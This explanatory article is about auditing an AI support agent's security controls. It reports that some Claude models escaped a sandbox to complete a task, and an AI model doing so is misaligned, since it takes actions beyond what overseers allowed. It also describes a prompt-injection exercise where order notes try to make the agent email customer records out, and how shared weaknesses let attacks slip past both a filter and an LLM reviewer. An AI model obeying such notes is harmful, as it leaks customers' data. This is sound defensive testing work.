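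The taxonomy treats data theft as addressed when the filesystem, network and credential layers all score at least 2. The support agent's sandbox can meet this condition even while the mail tool, which runs outside the sandbox, sends customer data to a stranger. The taxonomy excludes prompt injection and poisoned models by design, since it scores what an agent can do, not why it might do harm. It therefore covers only isolation, the first of the three baseline controls.

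### A combined exercise

Testing the whole route from hostile text to an outgoing message shows how the controls work together. The auditor sets up a test copy of the system with no real customers or keys. They create a dummy customer record and add a delivery note to that customer's order, asking the agent to send the record to a mailbox the auditor controls. The mail tool should refuse, because its rule allows replies only to the customer.

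The auditor runs 40 differently worded notes three times. The first run has every control on, and the second has the filter off. In the third, the filter stays off and the mail tool has a deliberately permissive rule that also accepts the auditor's address. The rule should permit only that one extra address, so that a mistake can't send mail to a stranger. These results are invented:

| Run | Notes the filter removed | Forbidden emails the model requested | Requests the mail tool refused | Emails that arrived |
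|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All controls on | 34 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2. Filter off | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 3. Filter off, permissive mail rule | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

In the first run, the filter stopped 34 of the 40 attempts, the model ignored three, and the mail tool stopped the last three. An auditor who looked only at the empty mailbox might have credited the filter with stopping all 40. The second run shows that the mail tool's rule works without the filter. If the model had ignored all 40 notes in that run, the rule would not have been tested.

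The third run confirms that the first two were fair tests. Thirteen emails arrived, so the notes can fool this model and the mailbox works. If none had arrived, the zeros above could have come from a broken mail server. The difference between 12 and 13 doesn't matter because the model's answers vary between runs.

A fourth run, with the filter on and the permissive rule still in place, would show what happens if someone loosens the mail tool's restrictions because the shop has a filter. About three emails should arrive.

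The agent might also try to upload the record with a Python script, so the auditor checks the proxy's log in every run and counts those attempts separately. Afterwards, the auditor restores the strict rule and repeats the first run.

TechRadar's contributor notes that the taxonomy scores whether logs exist but not how quickly a warning reaches a person, and that it has no layer for what happens after containment fails. During the exercise, the auditor can also record how long somebody takes to respond after the first refused email, and whether that person knows how to stop the agent.

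### When failure rates multiply

Suppose the filter misses 5% of hostile emails, and a language model that reviews the agent's tool calls misses 10% of the resulting attacks. It is tempting to multiply the two and claim that only 0.5% get past both. The correct calculation is:

```
both miss = share the filter misses
            × share of those that the reviewer also misses
```

The reviewer misses 10% of the hostile emails that get past the filter only if the reviewer does as well on those emails as on the rest. In that case, 50 of 10,000 hostile emails (0.5%) get past both controls. If the reviewer misses every email the filter misses, 500 (5%) get past both. The reviewer's overall miss rate can be 10% in either case, so testing each control separately doesn't show which case applies.

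A single shared weakness is enough to cause most of the difference. Suppose that 4% of the hostile emails are in Polish and neither control understands Polish. On all other emails, the filter misses about 1.04% and the reviewer 6.25%, independently of each other:

```
filter misses:    0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104          = 5%
reviewer misses:  0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625          = 10%
both miss:        0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104 × 0.0625 = about 4.1%
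```

That is eight times the figure from simple multiplication, and an attacker who writes only in Polish succeeds every time.

Deterministic controls can also share weaknesses. An attacker who escapes from the sandbox gets past every rule enforced inside it, so the taxonomy's guide caps such a rule's score at that of the compute isolation around it. Two controls may also run under the same account or get their text from the same harness. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven "independent" control layers and reports that none of the company's attacking agents has escaped. That result is encouraging, but to establish that the layers are independent, the company would have to disable them one at a time or record every layer's verdict on the same attacks.

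The combined exercise provides a small check of this kind. Without the filter, the model obeyed 12 of the 40 notes, or 30%. It obeyed three of the six notes that got past the filter in the first run. This could mean that notes that get past the filter are also more likely to work on the model, but at a 30% rate, chance would produce three or more out of six about a quarter of the time. The auditor needs far more than six missed notes to tell whether the difference is real.

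### Changes that void a result

A result applies to the system the auditor tested. The shop should store the model's digest, the tool list, the filter version, the allowed destinations and the kernel version with each result. Software can then compare these with the live system every day and mark the results affected by any change as expired.

| Change | What the auditor repeats | What can usually stand |
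|---|---|---|
| New model | Signature check, backdoor scan, filter measurements, combined exercise | Direct tests of the refund limit |
| New tool | Tool inventory, forbidden calls, combined exercise | Model signature |
| New tool description | Comparison with the approved baseline, combined exercise | Direct calls to the tool, if its code is unchanged |
| New filter version | Error rates, length and failure tests, combined exercise | Refund limit, sandbox and model checks |
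| New allowed destination | All connection attempts, review of what the destination can forward | File restrictions, model signature |
| New kernel | Isolation, file and resource tests, firewall rules | Filter error rates, model signature |

The refund limit result still holds after a change of model because the auditor tested the limit by calling the payment service directly. The sandbox test results also remain true, but the list of attempts may no longer be long enough. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and finds that more capable models are better at discovering routes nobody thought to forbid. A new model is therefore a good reason to add attempts to the list.

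Small changes to one control can also break another. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* says that changes such as adding a permitted host or attaching a new hook need care so that they don't undermine what the existing layers enforce.

Retesting shouldn't delay security fixes. If a kernel update closes a known escape, the shop should install it first and run the isolation tests right after. Most of those tests are scripts that can run automatically. The shop won't hear about every change, particularly at a hosted model or MCP server, so it also needs some tests on a fixed schedule. Running the scripts nightly and the combined exercise every three months seems reasonable for the support agent.

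When OWASP releases a new version of its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, the technical results of an audit remain valid, but the auditor has to match them to the requirements again. According to the standard, even a minor version can add, remove or materially edit requirements. The requirements changed much more before version 1.0. A June talk listed by OWASP (2026) described more than 400 requirements, and the released standard has 191. Requirement C9.4.3 covers tamper-evident logs in the draft chapter on agents, but scheduled credential replacement in version 1.0.

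### Whether checklists reward paperwork

A common objection to checklists is that people learn to complete the list instead of securing the system, and the wording of some items makes this easy. *Agent Platform Security Checklist*, a practitioner's guide for agent platform builders, includes the item "A prompt filtering service is enabled for both input and output". A team could meet the input requirement with Prompt Guard, even though adaptive attacks still succeeded in 94% of cases with that filter on. The next item warns against relying on filtering alone, but a busy team could quickly tick both.

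Beard accepts part of the objection. He writes that governance documents alone don't prove that controls work, and he advises against treating AISVS as an annual checklist. This advice suits his employer, which sells security testing, but the leftover address tool supports it, because a policy limiting the agent to approved tools would have looked perfect while that tool was live.

The same case is also the best answer to the objection. Nobody was looking for the address tool, and the auditor found it because the checklist required a comparison with the running system. Checklists are good for catching what people forget. The objection is strong for items that a document can satisfy, but much weaker for items that require trying to break a rule.

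If the auditor sends the same 40 notes every quarter, somebody will eventually tune the filter to those notes, so the auditor should keep some wordings secret and replace the others. The report shouldn't reduce the table to a count of passed rows, because one failed row can matter more than all the other rows together. No list of tests covers everything, so the auditor should also reserve some time to explore the system without one.

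*Agent Platform Security Checklist* explains why each item matters and recommends specific settings and products, which AISVS avoids on principle. It also includes a check that the organisation can recover anything the agent deletes. But it has no test procedures or levels, and it doesn't specify which events require a new test. Its supply-chain section calls for pinning frameworks, MCP servers and skills to exact versions but never mentions the model's weights, so an organisation could follow every item and still run a model that has been swapped.

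RAND, a US research organisation, links each control in its catalogue to the threats it should reduce. This helps a team justify the cost of a control or judge what it loses by leaving one out. For models built into products, the catalogue also covers organisational work, such as keeping a central inventory of models, reviewing every change to training data and rewarding people who report ways round a model's safeguards. The catalogue doesn't define what counts as a pass. For example, "Restrict LLMs' access to network resources" could describe a sandbox with no network access or one with 300 allowed destinations. Its threat codes are also out of date. It lists excessive agency as LLM08, but the risk is third in OWASP's 2026 list.

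Of the three, AISVS is the best basis for the table because its requirements are written to be tested and are graded by level. RAND's catalogue can supply the reasons for each row, and the practitioner's checklist can suggest settings. The shop has to add the owners and the retest events itself, since none of the three includes them. OWASP also announced an Agent Control Standard in September 2026, and the auditor should check it for requirements that the table lacks.
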